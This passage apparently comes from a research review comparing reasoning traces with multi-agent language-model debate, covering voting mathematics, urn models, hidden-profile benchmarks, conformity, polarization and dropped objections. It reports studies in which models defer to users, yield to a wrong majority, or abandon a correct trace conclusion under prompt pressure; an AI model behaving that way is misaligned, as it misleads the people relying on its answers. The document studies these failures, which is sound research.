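If each member independently has a 0.3 probability of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that four members know has a 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76 probability of being mentioned, compared with 0.30 for a fact that only one member knows. The group therefore neglects private facts even though nobody is biased against them.

In a trace, this asymmetry disappears for facts in the prompt, because every voice shares the same prompt. But facts still differ in salience, meaning how likely the model is to write about them at any given point. The formula can describe this too if *p* is the chance that a fact comes up in one turn and *n* is the number of turns. Over ten turns, a fact with *p* = 0.05 comes up with probability 0.40, and a fact with *p* = 0.3 with probability 0.97. The less salient fact would need about 70 turns to reach 0.97.

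These figures assume that each turn is an independent draw, but later turns in a trace depend on earlier ones. An early misreading of the question could steer all ten turns away from the fact. Suppose that half of all traces start with such a misreading and the fact never comes up in them, while in the other half it has a 10% chance of coming up on each turn. The average chance per turn is still 5%, but the fact now comes up in only about 33% of traces. Dependence can also help, for instance if one voice asks what the others have overlooked.

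The same reasoning applies to facts the model learned in training that are not in the prompt. A trace that discusses the date of the night train may lead the model to recall the clock change, while one that discusses only the timetable may not. Such a fact is the closest thing in a trace to private information, though it stops being private as soon as any voice writes it down.

### Agreement without an audience

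Most of the conformity in Asch's experiments depended on other people hearing the participants' answers. A voice in a reasoning trace has no reputation to protect, but the trace could still show the same behaviour because models learn from text by people who did. That text includes discussions in which someone raises a good objection and then politely drops it.

Later training may strengthen this habit. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models often defer to what users write. But deferring to a user is different from one voice deferring to another, and training on problems with checkable answers should discourage giving way to a wrong answer, because doing so loses the reward. This protection is probably weaker when nobody can check the answer.

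Researchers could test a trace for this fault by inserting the same flawed step into two copies, once as a confident colleague's proposal and once as a neutral line of working, and comparing how often the model accepts it. Counting agreements can't show the fault, because a voice may agree with a step because it is correct.

### First preferences and earlier text

People working alone also discount facts that contradict their first preference, so this cause doesn't need a group. A model might do something similar because, in the text it learned from, arguments for an answer are often followed by more arguments for it. To test this, a researcher could start several traces with different candidate answers, add the same new fact to each, and measure how far the fact shifts the final answer.

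Dependence on earlier text is broader than attachment to a first answer. A wrong sum in the third line can spoil a trace even if no voice has proposed an answer yet. Shin compares the effect in groups of models to an informational cascade, in which people who decide one after another see their predecessors' choices and reasonably ignore their own evidence. A strict cascade requires private evidence, so it can't arise among voices that share a prompt. Dependence also makes correction possible, since the model can object to an error only if the error is in the text it is reading.

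Groups of model agents show both effects. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, ran five-round debates among four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B. On one set of 300 questions, the majority's accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. But the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 84% to 76%, because agents abandoned some correct answers.

### How many voices is one model worth?

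Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of five independent voices is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each voice is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.32 that the majority is right. A majority vote is therefore more accurate than a single voice when each voice is usually right, and less accurate when each is usually wrong.

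Voices from one model are not independent. The effective number of voices is the number of independent voices that would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of *n* voices, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five voices with r = 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent voices. Adding more voices can't raise the effective number above 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. The value of one casino player's repeated guesses had a limit of the same form.

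*TRACE* (2026) applies this formula to debates among copies of one model and concludes that such a debate approximates a single agent. An extra agent then helps only to the extent that it adds independence. *TRACE* describes this use of the formula as a modelling assumption, and the value of 0.6 is only an illustration. We can't get a real value from Herrmann and colleagues' persona directions, because those directions describe internal activity rather than the correlation between the voices' errors.

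The effective number describes how steady an average is, so it can mislead when applied to a vote. Two invented cases with five voices and an average accuracy of 60% show why:

- **Copying.** On 60% of occasions, all five voices repeat one voice's answer, and otherwise they are independent. This gives r = 0.6. The majority is right 63% of the time, a small gain.
- **Uneven difficulty.** The voices never copy each other, but each is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 25% of the time on the other half. They therefore tend to be right or wrong together, with r ≈ 0.5. The majority is right on nearly all of the easy questions and about 10% of the hard ones, or 55% overall, which is worse than a single voice.

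When questions vary in difficulty, the formula gives about 1.6 effective voices, which suggests a slight benefit from voting, but the vote does harm. The effect of voting depends on whether the model's errors are scattered or concentrated in questions it usually gets wrong.

### A theorem that debate changes nothing on average

Voices in a trace also respond to each other, which a vote does not capture. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studies such exchanges in multi-agent debate and proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round.

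In the model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, then puts it back. It then reads the other agents' answers and adds one ball of the matching colour for each of them, plus one for its own answer.

Suppose that five identical agents each start with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each has a 60% chance of answering correctly, so on average three of the five answers are right. The expected belief after one round is

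(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6,

which is where it started. In general, if the urn holds S balls, a share p of them is right, and the agent reads N answers, then the new expected share is (Sp + Np) / (S + N) = p. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

A single debate can still raise or lower the agents' belief in the correct answer, even though these changes cancel on average. If all five agents are right in the first round, each agent's belief rises to 11/15, or 73%. If all five are wrong, it falls to 40%.

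In this example, however, a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time before the exchange and 67.5% after it, because an unlucky round lowers the vote's accuracy more than a lucky round raises it. Debate can therefore do slightly worse than voting even if the average agent is as accurate as before.

The theorem requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds if all agents start out identical and read everyone's answers. It also holds for an agent that reads only its own previous answers, which Choi and colleagues liken to repeated self-refinement. That case is the closest to a single trace, but it leaves out the trace's reasoning, because agents in this model count answers and give a proved answer no more weight than a guess.

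Choi and colleagues tested debate on seven sets of questions, using five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. They tried three ways of connecting the agents and up to five rounds:

| Model | One agent alone | Best average for any debate | Majority vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate did better than voting on some subjects, such as medical questions, where debate with Qwen scored 82% to voting's 79%. The difference between the two methods was also small with a larger Qwen model and with GPT-4.

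The evidence that belief stays constant is weaker. The agents' average accuracy was mostly flat from round 1 to round 5, but Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The paper's round 1 also comes after one exchange, so a chart that starts there leaves out any change from the agents' solo accuracy. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 81% alone and 54% in round 1, and the theorem doesn't predict such a large fall.

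The comparison with voting also depends on how researchers extract answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, Choi and colleagues found that voting beat debate by 94% to 89%. When they used an earlier study's extraction method, debate won by 75% to 67%. Some of the gains earlier studies attributed to debate may therefore have come from marking errors. The models also had at most 512 tokens for each answer, far fewer than a reasoning model often uses in a trace.

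### What lets an exchange improve an answer

An exchange can raise expected accuracy if something makes right answers more persuasive than wrong ones. The agent's own criticism of what it reads might do this. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds such criticism to the urn model by having the agent also add balls after each round according to its own assessment of the arguments.

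Continuing the example, suppose that the agent adds five balls for its own assessment and that four of them are for the right answer. Its expected belief becomes

(6 + 3 + 4) / (10 + 5 + 5) = 0.65.

If only two of the five support the right answer, the belief falls to 0.55. Criticism therefore helps only if it favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief does. The gains shrink with each round because the urn gets fuller. The agents also read increasingly similar text, so their errors become more correlated and voting helps less.

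To test this, Liu and colleagues trained models to judge pairs of their own conflicting solutions. With ordinary reasoning training, one round of debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base was 0.6 points less accurate than their initial vote, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. With the additional training, it was 4.9 points more accurate. So it seems that a model can learn to benefit from an exchange.

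Calibrated confidence is another way to favour right answers. Confidence is calibrated if, for instance, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected belief rises in the urn model if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more often right. They trained models to state calibrated confidence and to use other agents' confidence. In 15 of 16 comparisons, this improved accuracy over similar training that did not reward confidence, by up to about five points. But if a model is confidently wrong, the same weighting will spread its errors.

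Diverse starting answers help for a different reason. They make it more likely that at least one is right. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers and started the debate with the five that differed most. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91%. That increase is surprisingly large, since the average number of different answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61.

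In ordinary debates, the diversity of starting answers hardly predicted how much the debate helped. The correlation was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, and both are statistically significant only because there were more than 26,000 cases. A diverse set of answers may include a right one, but the agents still have to recognise it.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, describe a competing theory by Hu and colleagues (2025), in which a single correct starting answer can be enough for debate to beat the vote. It assumes that this answer fits the true explanation better than any other and that agents update their beliefs accordingly. Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theories are compatible, because Choi's covers cases in which nothing distinguishes the right answer from the rest. Which theory applies to a model then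 depends on whether it can tell good reasoning from bad.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether debating agents respond to the content of each other's arguments. They took debates that contained both right and wrong answers, kept those candidate answers fixed, and showed an agent another agent's reasoning with the stated answer removed. Correct reasoning shifted the agent towards the right answer more than wrong reasoning of the same length did. In the weakest of four comparisons, the difference was equivalent to multiplying the odds of the right answer by about seven. The agents were therefore responding to content, which the original urn model doesn't allow for.

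In another test, three short messages in favour of the right answer raised accuracy from 33% to 66%. This result is less informative, because an agent that deferred to others would also have improved.

Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary debate among copies of Qwen3-4B scored an average of 3.2 points higher than a vote across 20 samples, but most of that gain came from a single set of 60 moral questions. The older Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing from debate, as Choi's theorem would predict. These models are small, and stronger ones may be better at judging arguments.

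### Can a trace gain accuracy without new data?

Shin proved that debate can't, on average, add information about the evidence. The theorem bounds mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The bound requires that each step depend only on the one before, that the same parameters produce every step, that the evidence appear only at the start, and that the process treat all agents' outputs alike.

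Shin argues that a single model's chain of thought can meet these conditions, and predicts that longer chains will lose more information. But the proof does not make a loss inevitable in an ordinary trace, whether a step means all the text so far or only the latest passage. In the first case, each step depends only on the one before it, but every step includes the prompt, so no information about the evidence is lost. In the second, a step can lose information, but the model also uses the prompt to write the next passage, so the proof does not apply.

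The bound would matter more if a system deleted the prompt and continued from a summary of its reasoning. Even some multi-agent debates avoid this problem. Choi and colleagues' prompts repeat the question in every round, so any evidence in it remains available to the agents.

Shin's experiments show that reasoning can get worse while answers stay fairly accurate. On 300 scientific claims, one form of debate kept 88% of GPT-4o's original accuracy, while a score for how well the evidence supported its reasoning fell by 43%. Shin acknowledges that the score doesn't measure mutual information, so the drop doesn't confirm the bound. The largest drop, 98%, came when debate ended in a majority vote, but the output was then a verdict of about 30 characters, which left almost no reasoning to score.

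A more useful comparison is between two methods that had the model question its own reasoning. The support score was higher when the model consulted the evidence again at each step (0.343) than when it did not (0.308), but neither method improved on a direct answer (0.349).

Even where the bound holds, a trace can become more accurate. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime. One voice guesses that it is. Another notices that 8,051 equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. The second voice corrects the answer without adding information about the number in Shin's sense, because the factors follow from the number given in the prompt.

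Under mutual information, every consequence of the evidence counts as already available, however much work it takes to derive. A model has to do that work, and it can use a trace to do so. The urn model similarly leaves out improvements that agents make through their own reasoning, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

There is some evidence of such gains in groups. Zhao and colleagues applied the same procedure for choosing a final answer at different stages of debate. Accuracy rose from 76.5% on the agents' initial answers to 78.3% after two rounds and 78.5% after three, with no new data. But the extra rounds gave the agents more computation, so the improvement may not have required an exchange between them.

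Computation can't supply a fact that is neither in the prompt nor in what the model has learned. If the train crosses into another time zone and that fact is missing, more voices will only give the model more chances to confirm the wrong journey time.

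## Do groups of language models fail as human groups do?

They do in some ways. Like human groups, groups of model agents lose facts that only one member holds, though seemingly for a somewhat different reason. In most comparisons, they also end up agreeing more than people would. Results on polarization are conflicting. All of this evidence comes from separate agents that exchange messages, so it applies to reasoning traces only by analogy.

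### Facts that only one agent holds

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of model agents. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. West City lies across a bridge, East Town through a tunnel, and North Hill up a driveway or walking trails. Every agent knows that a mudslide has blocked the trails, which makes North Hill look worst. Each agent also has one of four private facts: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has stopped the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

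Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from experiments on people, and selected the other 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 had generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own. In the discussions, agents spoke in turn, had to keep each message to one or two sentences, and were not told that the others might have different information.

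Across 15 models from four families, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Stasser and Titus found a similar gap among students (24% against 83%), although they counted group decisions and used a different task.

Results varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1% after discussion, while GPT-5 Nano did not improve. Larger models and better individual reasoners did not reliably do better in groups, so better individual reasoning may not be enough to fix the problem. But the best models of December 2026 are considerably stronger than any of these, so the 30.1% figure may not apply to them.

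Li and colleagues also had 96 people, in groups of four, work on the three tasks that the researchers had written themselves:

| Share of correct answers | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between partial and full information for people, and about 31% of it for GPT-4.1. The model agents used a complete set of facts better than people did, but were worse at assembling one. However, people had 15 minutes of free text chat, while the agents were limited to one or two sentences, which may have held them back.

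### Failing to share facts or failing to use them

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to agents not considering what others might know but have not yet said. Before disclosing their private facts, the agents settle on the option that the shared facts favour, often with a remark such as "I agree—let's choose East Town".

To test this, the researchers made every agent share everything it knew in the first round. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding an agent that only summarised what the others had said raised accuracy less, to 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini. So the agents could use the facts well once they had been stated.

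Faulmüller and colleagues found that people who had already stated a preference often failed to choose the best option even when given all the facts. Comparing them with language models isn't quite fair, because the discussion prompts that Li and colleagues print do not show an agent its own earlier vote, so the agents may have had no first preference to defend.

Forced disclosure is also the condition most like a single trace, because all the voices in a trace share one prompt. By analogy, a model reasoning in several voices should be able to use the facts in its prompt well, though this may not hold once it has committed to an answer.

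Milder remedies had mixed effects on the three hand-written tasks. Telling agents that they might hold different information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds of discussion to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Telling one agent in four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Gemini was already pooling its facts well on these tasks, and the assigned dissenter apparently disrupted this.

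Li and colleagues also report that larger groups do worse. The gain from discussion was 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one point with seven. But the trend is uneven, with a gain of 6 points for five agents and 20 for six, and each of the larger sizes had only five tasks.

The most successful practical remedy was a short structured protocol. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts that matter to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. On the same 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

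These gains may overstate what the protocol would achieve on the whole benchmark. GPT-4.1 groups of four averaged 32.1% over 58 tasks with ordinary discussion, so the 18 tasks seem to have been unusually hard for them. The protocol also comes fairly close to forced disclosure, since in the evacuation task an agent that shares two facts each round reveals half of the eight it holds.

A more elaborate remedy puts a controller outside the group in charge of the discussion. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), agents report after every message how likely they think each option is. The controller estimates how much they disagree and whether the last message added anything new. It then requests a challenge, a clarification or more evidence from either the agent furthest from the group's view or the one that has spoken least. It treats agreement as premature if average belief in the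 leading option passes 70% early on and the latest message added little evidence. Babu and colleagues report that, across 12 models, this method was more accurate than fixed or unstructured discussion, and sometimes more accurate than giving every agent all the evidence.

### Agreement in replayed human groups

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (September 2026) compares model groups with the human groups they were meant to imitate. The researcher took records of 100 online groups discussing the Wason card task and created one agent for each participant. Each agent started with the answer its participant had given before the discussion. Without these starting answers, most agents would have solved the puzzle. All agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, in either chat or reasoning mode.

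Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% ended with every member giving the same final answer, compared with 85.2% of the matching chat-mode groups and 95.6% of the reasoning-mode groups.

The restriction to 45 groups matters because about a fifth of the people never posted a message. The records carry forward a silent member's last selection, so one outdated answer can break a group's unanimity. Under this scoring, only 24.0% of all 100 human groups agreed fully. The agents almost never stayed silent. The researcher chose the restricted comparison after seeing the results, which is normally a reason for caution. But a comparison using only the answers people had submitted gave almost identical gaps of 34 and 44 points. Agreement also stayed high when the researcher switched off the rule that ended a discussion once everyone agreed.

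Groups sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Of all 100 human groups, 11% agreed on the right answer and 13% on a wrong one. The corresponding figures were 54% and 32% for chat-mode groups, and 84% and 12% for reasoning-mode groups. From these figures, reasoning-mode groups might seem to agree so often simply because they are good at the task.

To check this, the researcher disguised the puzzle by replacing its letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", while keeping its logical structure. Reasoning-mode groups still agreed fully 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer and only 24.7% on the right one. The disguised rule is less natural, and the words have their own associations, so the agents may all have misread it in the same way. Whatever the cause, an observer could not have taken near-total agreement as a sign that the groups were right.

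Human and simulated groups can also respond similarly to an experiment but differ in how much their members disagree. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to imitate human groups making foreign-policy decisions. Some groups were made up of equals, and others had a leader who listened to advisers. The manipulations moved people and agents in the same direction in five of six comparisons. For example, both took more risks when the choice was framed as a loss.

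The agents' final answers varied less than people's on two of the three tasks. On the third, a choice between responses to an epidemic, simulated groups with a leader disagreed slightly more than the human groups (an average variance of 0.178 against 0.142). Agents in these simulations therefore often agree more than people do, but this depends on the task.

### Persuasion or sameness

Agents may agree because they persuade each other, or because copies of one model reach the same answer separately. To tell these apart, the Wason researcher ran the familiar puzzle again with messages hidden. Each agent reconsidered its answer over the same number of rounds but read nothing from the others:

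| Mode | Messages | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% | 31.0% |
| Chat | Visible | 55.0% | 32.0% | 87.0% |
| Reasoning | Hidden | 91.0% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Reasoning | Visible | 88.3% | 11.7% | 100% |

In chat mode, most of the agreement came from exchanging messages. Messages doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer, but they increased agreement on wrong answers almost sevenfold. In reasoning mode, agents mostly agreed because they reached the same answer independently. Only about 11% of these agents started with the right answer, yet in 91% of groups every agent found it on its own. Reading each other's messages then led some groups to agree on a wrong answer instead.

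The researcher did not repeat this control on the disguised puzzle, so we don't know whether members of the reasoning-mode groups talked each other into their wrong answers or shared a misreading from the start. A misreading common to all copies of a model would probably affect every voice in a trace too, whereas persuasion depends on how the voices respond to one another.

A small study in the same paper, on a question with no right answer, suggests the opposite. The researcher used agents to replay discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring by five groups from a Japanese class, 20 people in total. The agents converged less than the students had and moved less from their assigned opinions. One possible reason is that the copies had no known solution to converge on. Five groups are too few to establish this.

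In a much larger experiment on questions without right answers, agents' opinions converged strongly. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, had groups of 25 agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration or electoral politics for ten rounds. Each agent had an occupation and a starting position, with equal numbers on both sides. The researchers paired every group with a solo run of the same agents, in which each agent saw only its own previous replies. Another model rated each reply from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and the variance of these ratings measured how much opinions differed.

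Agents working alone lost 44% of their variance on average. In groups, they lost between 70% and 86%, depending on how many others each agent could read. Groups ended less diverse than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 comparisons, so interaction reduced diversity. But at least half of the average loss in groups also occurred without interaction, nearly all of it the first time agents rewrote their replies. Without the solo runs, the whole loss would have looked like an effect of discussion.

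Fadel and colleagues used older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek V4 Flash, and their groups were larger than the classroom ones. Any of these differences might explain why their agents converged and the classroom agents did not. Their solo runs also suggest a control for traces. If a model's opinion drifts when it merely restates its view, similar drift in a multi-voice trace need not come from one voice persuading another.

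### Yielding to a wrong majority

Model agents can also follow a majority that is plainly wrong, though on average they seem to do so less often than people. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed a model seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. Across 12 open models and nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison task, the models switched from their own answer to the group's 13.3% of the time. The rate was 32% in the human experiment on which they based their design.

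Conformity rose to 16.7% when the majority belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when the majority belonged to another group. People showed the same pattern more strongly, with rates of 58% and 8%. Even meaningless labels had an effect. Models told they were in "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time. The questions had not changed, so the models were not checking the answers more carefully.

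An ally who gave the right answer reduced conformity less reliably than in Asch's experiments. When a model faced a wrong majority from its own group, a correct ally from the same group made almost no difference to conformity (16.4% against 16.7%), and a correct ally from the other group raised it to 21.4%. This is hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence, because both allies gave the right answer.

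All these figures come from models that had to answer immediately. When Soffer and colleagues asked them to reason step by step first, basic conformity halved to 6.7%, and most of the effects of group labels became too small to detect. This is mildly encouraging for traces, since they consist of such reasoning and their voices usually have no group labels. But the wrong majority was in the prompt, and a model might treat a claim from its own earlier reasoning quite differently.

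### Polarization and biased consensus

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested for group polarization directly with a simulation based on Moscovici and Zavalloni's 1969 experiment. Four agents began with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, an average of 1.5. They discussed a question until they agreed, then rated it again individually.

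The agents did not polarize. Across 24 configurations of three models and various wordings, the average rating moved by −0.09, slightly towards the middle. In 21 of the 24 runs, the final average was between 1 and 2, which suggests that the agents compromised. Instructing them to say what they really thought made the discussions two and a half times as long, but the ratings still ended near the middle. The shift varied considerably, though, with a standard deviation of 0.56 across configurations, and it was −0.44 with one wording of the agents' profiles.

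Fadel and colleagues' groups, by contrast, became more extreme. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups and fell to 0.60 when the same agents worked alone. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that held a position ended on the same side. In 21 of those, all 25 agents were at the very end of the scale.

This isn't quite group polarization either, because the groups started evenly split and had no shared leaning to strengthen. The model's own leaning or a small early lead could have decided which side won. The scoring model also tended to rate replies as more extreme than a human reader did, usually by one step on a seven-point scale. That alone would not explain why groups and solo agents moved in opposite directions.

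In their most effective remedy, Fadel and colleagues showed each agent the arguments in two orders and accepted a change of position only if both orders moved the agent the same way. They also brought back arguments from a side that was disappearing and challenged agents whose positions had stopped changing. The number of runs that ended wholly on one side fell from 53 to 5, but variance still fell to half its starting value in 91 of the 108 runs. The model that measured the opinions also helped decide which changes to accept, so the results may overstate the benefit.

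How could a weak individual leaning turn into a near-unanimous group bias? Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model from physics in which agents repeatedly choose between two options. Let m be the group's average choice, from −1 (all choose one option) to +1 (all choose the other). In simplified form, the average in the next round is

m(next) = tanh((k × m + h) / T).

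Here h is each agent's own bias, k is the influence of the other agents, and T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

Suppose that k is 1, h is only 0.05, and the group starts evenly split. With T = 0.5, the average rises over five rounds from 0 to 0.10, 0.29, 0.59, 0.86 and 0.95, by which point about 97% of choices follow the bias. With T = 2, the average settles at 0.05, and about 52% of choices follow the bias. The shift between these outcomes happens around k/T = 1. Above that point, the agents' influence on each other outweighs the randomness, and even a slight bias can spread to most of the group. The shift is more gradual in small groups.

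Okawa observed this pattern in two realistic tasks. Agents that chose investments moved towards American shares, and agents that judged the quality of other models' answers moved towards answers from their own model. At low temperatures, the groups settled on the biased choice within one or two rounds, and their decisions became less accurate or less profitable. Higher temperatures made the groups more resistant to the bias. Mixing GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek agents also weakened the biased consensus but did not remove it.

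The physics equation fits the language models imperfectly. When Okawa estimated the pull between agents from their choices, the estimates for the GPT models were negative, meaning that these models conformed weakly or not at all. Yet GPT-4.1 Nano was among the models that reached a biased consensus. The equation also ignores the agents' arguments, so it describes groups whose members react to each other's answers better than groups whose members examine each other's reasons.

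### Personas against different models

Designers try to make agents less alike by giving copies of one model different personas or by combining different models. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared the two methods using 23 small open models. They also compared their standard debate, which had three agents and three rounds, with a vote across nine independent answers, which required the same number of responses.

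Different models were the more useful source of diversity. When the first-round majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. But across 80 mixed teams, debate was 1.04 percentage points less accurate than a vote across nine answers from the same three models. As in *Debate or Vote*, most of the benefit came from having several answers to combine. A team's accuracy depended mainly on its members' ability. It ranged from 75.6% for three weak models to 93.7% for three strong ones.

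A technical fault can partly explain why debate scores poorly in such comparisons. Some transcripts grew so long that the models had no room left to reply, and their empty answers counted as wrong. For teams of copies of the same model, debate at first scored 1.84 points below voting. When Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected cases with more room, the difference was 0.06 points.

Personas mostly reduced accuracy. Teams with three nearly identical personas scored 4.3 points lower than ordinary debate on school mathematics and 7.3 points lower on common-sense questions. Making the personas as different as possible recovered some of the loss, but agents with more distinct personas did not disagree more often in their first answers. This supports Shin's doubts about how much copies of one model differ.

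The voices in a trace resemble personas more than different models, since one model writes them all. But these personas came from a deliberately eccentric list, which included a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and small models may have used much of their capacity to stay in character. A model that learned to write in several voices while training on problems with checkable answers may not have this problem.

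## Are minority considerations dropped within a trace or by a vote across traces?

Voting across traces drops minority considerations. When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, a vote discards every sample that got it right, and researchers have measured how often this happens. They know much less about single traces. Models abandon many of the steps in a trace, but no study seems to have followed sound objections from first mention to final answer and counted how many the model ignored.

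The search behind that statement covered only the preprint server arXiv. It looked for work on objections and candidate answers that traces drop, intermediate answers within a trace, and evidence that appears once compared with evidence that repeats. It did not cover work on models that identify a missing premise and answer anyway, or on caveats that appear in the trace but not in the answer.

### From an objection to the answer

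The closest direct evidence comes from *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which mapped how the steps of 1,260 traces depend on one another. A language model split each trace into short steps and linked related ones, such as a premise and its conclusion, or a statement and a later one that contradicts it. The links show which steps the final answer depends on.

In a study of three reasoning models, 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. Dropping material is therefore normal in a trace, and it often keeps mistakes out of the answer. But these figures cover only errors, so they don't show how many sound steps are also dropped.

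The same maps include explicit corrections, in which one step contradicts an earlier one. About 84% of the corrections were valid, compared with 64% of the statements they replaced. Corrections were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). Such objections seem to influence the result, although four out of five corrections either did not contribute to the final answer or contributed to a wrong one. Some of those probably belonged to approaches that were rightly abandoned.

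Expressions of doubt also helped predict whether a step was correct. Steps that drew criticism later in the trace were correct 45.6% of the time, compared with 78.1% for steps that drew approval. Still, discarding every criticised step would remove almost as many correct steps as incorrect ones.

A step with no link to the answer may still have affected it. Lee and colleagues compared their links with a measure of how much hiding an earlier step changes the model's predictions for a later one. On competition mathematics with QwQ-32B, this measure predicted the links no better than assuming that each step depends on the few steps just before it. The links therefore can't replace rerunning a trace without the objection.

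Traces also drop candidate answers. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a trace typically proposes many answers and commits to one. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) had models finish the same trace from many different points and took the most frequent result. This often beat the trace's own final answer, by up to 13% on one set of AIME problems. However, the new endings may have contained answers that were not in the original trace.

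A model can also drop an argument after it finishes reasoning. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, varied how much of a trace models could see when they wrote the answer. For two Qwen3 models, showing only the last line kept accuracy within 2 points of showing the whole trace, while removing only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. An objection that doesn't change the trace's conclusion therefore probably won't change the answer.

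They also tested how models answer when a trace's conclusion contradicts the evidence in the prompt. In one example, a model wrote its trace from a passage with an altered birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon. The researchers then put the original passage in the prompt and had the model answer directly after the old trace. Across the models they tested this way, 65.6% to 87.0% of answers in such conflicts repeated the outdated conclusion, even though the prompt contained the correct fact.

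The layout mattered a lot. When a new request presented the same trace as ordinary text and put the evidence after it, gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence in 78% of conflicts on one set of questions, up from 24%. The test is artificial because the trace was complete before the new fact arrived, so no voice could discuss it. But it does show that a model can fail to use a decisive fact in its prompt.

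*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases where prompts pressured Qwen3-32B to change its answer. Sometimes the trace reached the right answer but the response gave a different one. In 84% of these cases, the right letter was still the model's most probable choice immediately after the trace, so the switch happened after the reasoning ended. Automatically restoring the trace's conclusion spoiled more answers than it corrected.

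### Claims that appear once and claims that repeat

A trace may restate its leading answer many times and mention an objection to it only once. If models give more weight to claims that appear more often, the objection is at a disadvantage however good it is. Experiments with evidence in the prompt suggest that many models do weight claims this way.

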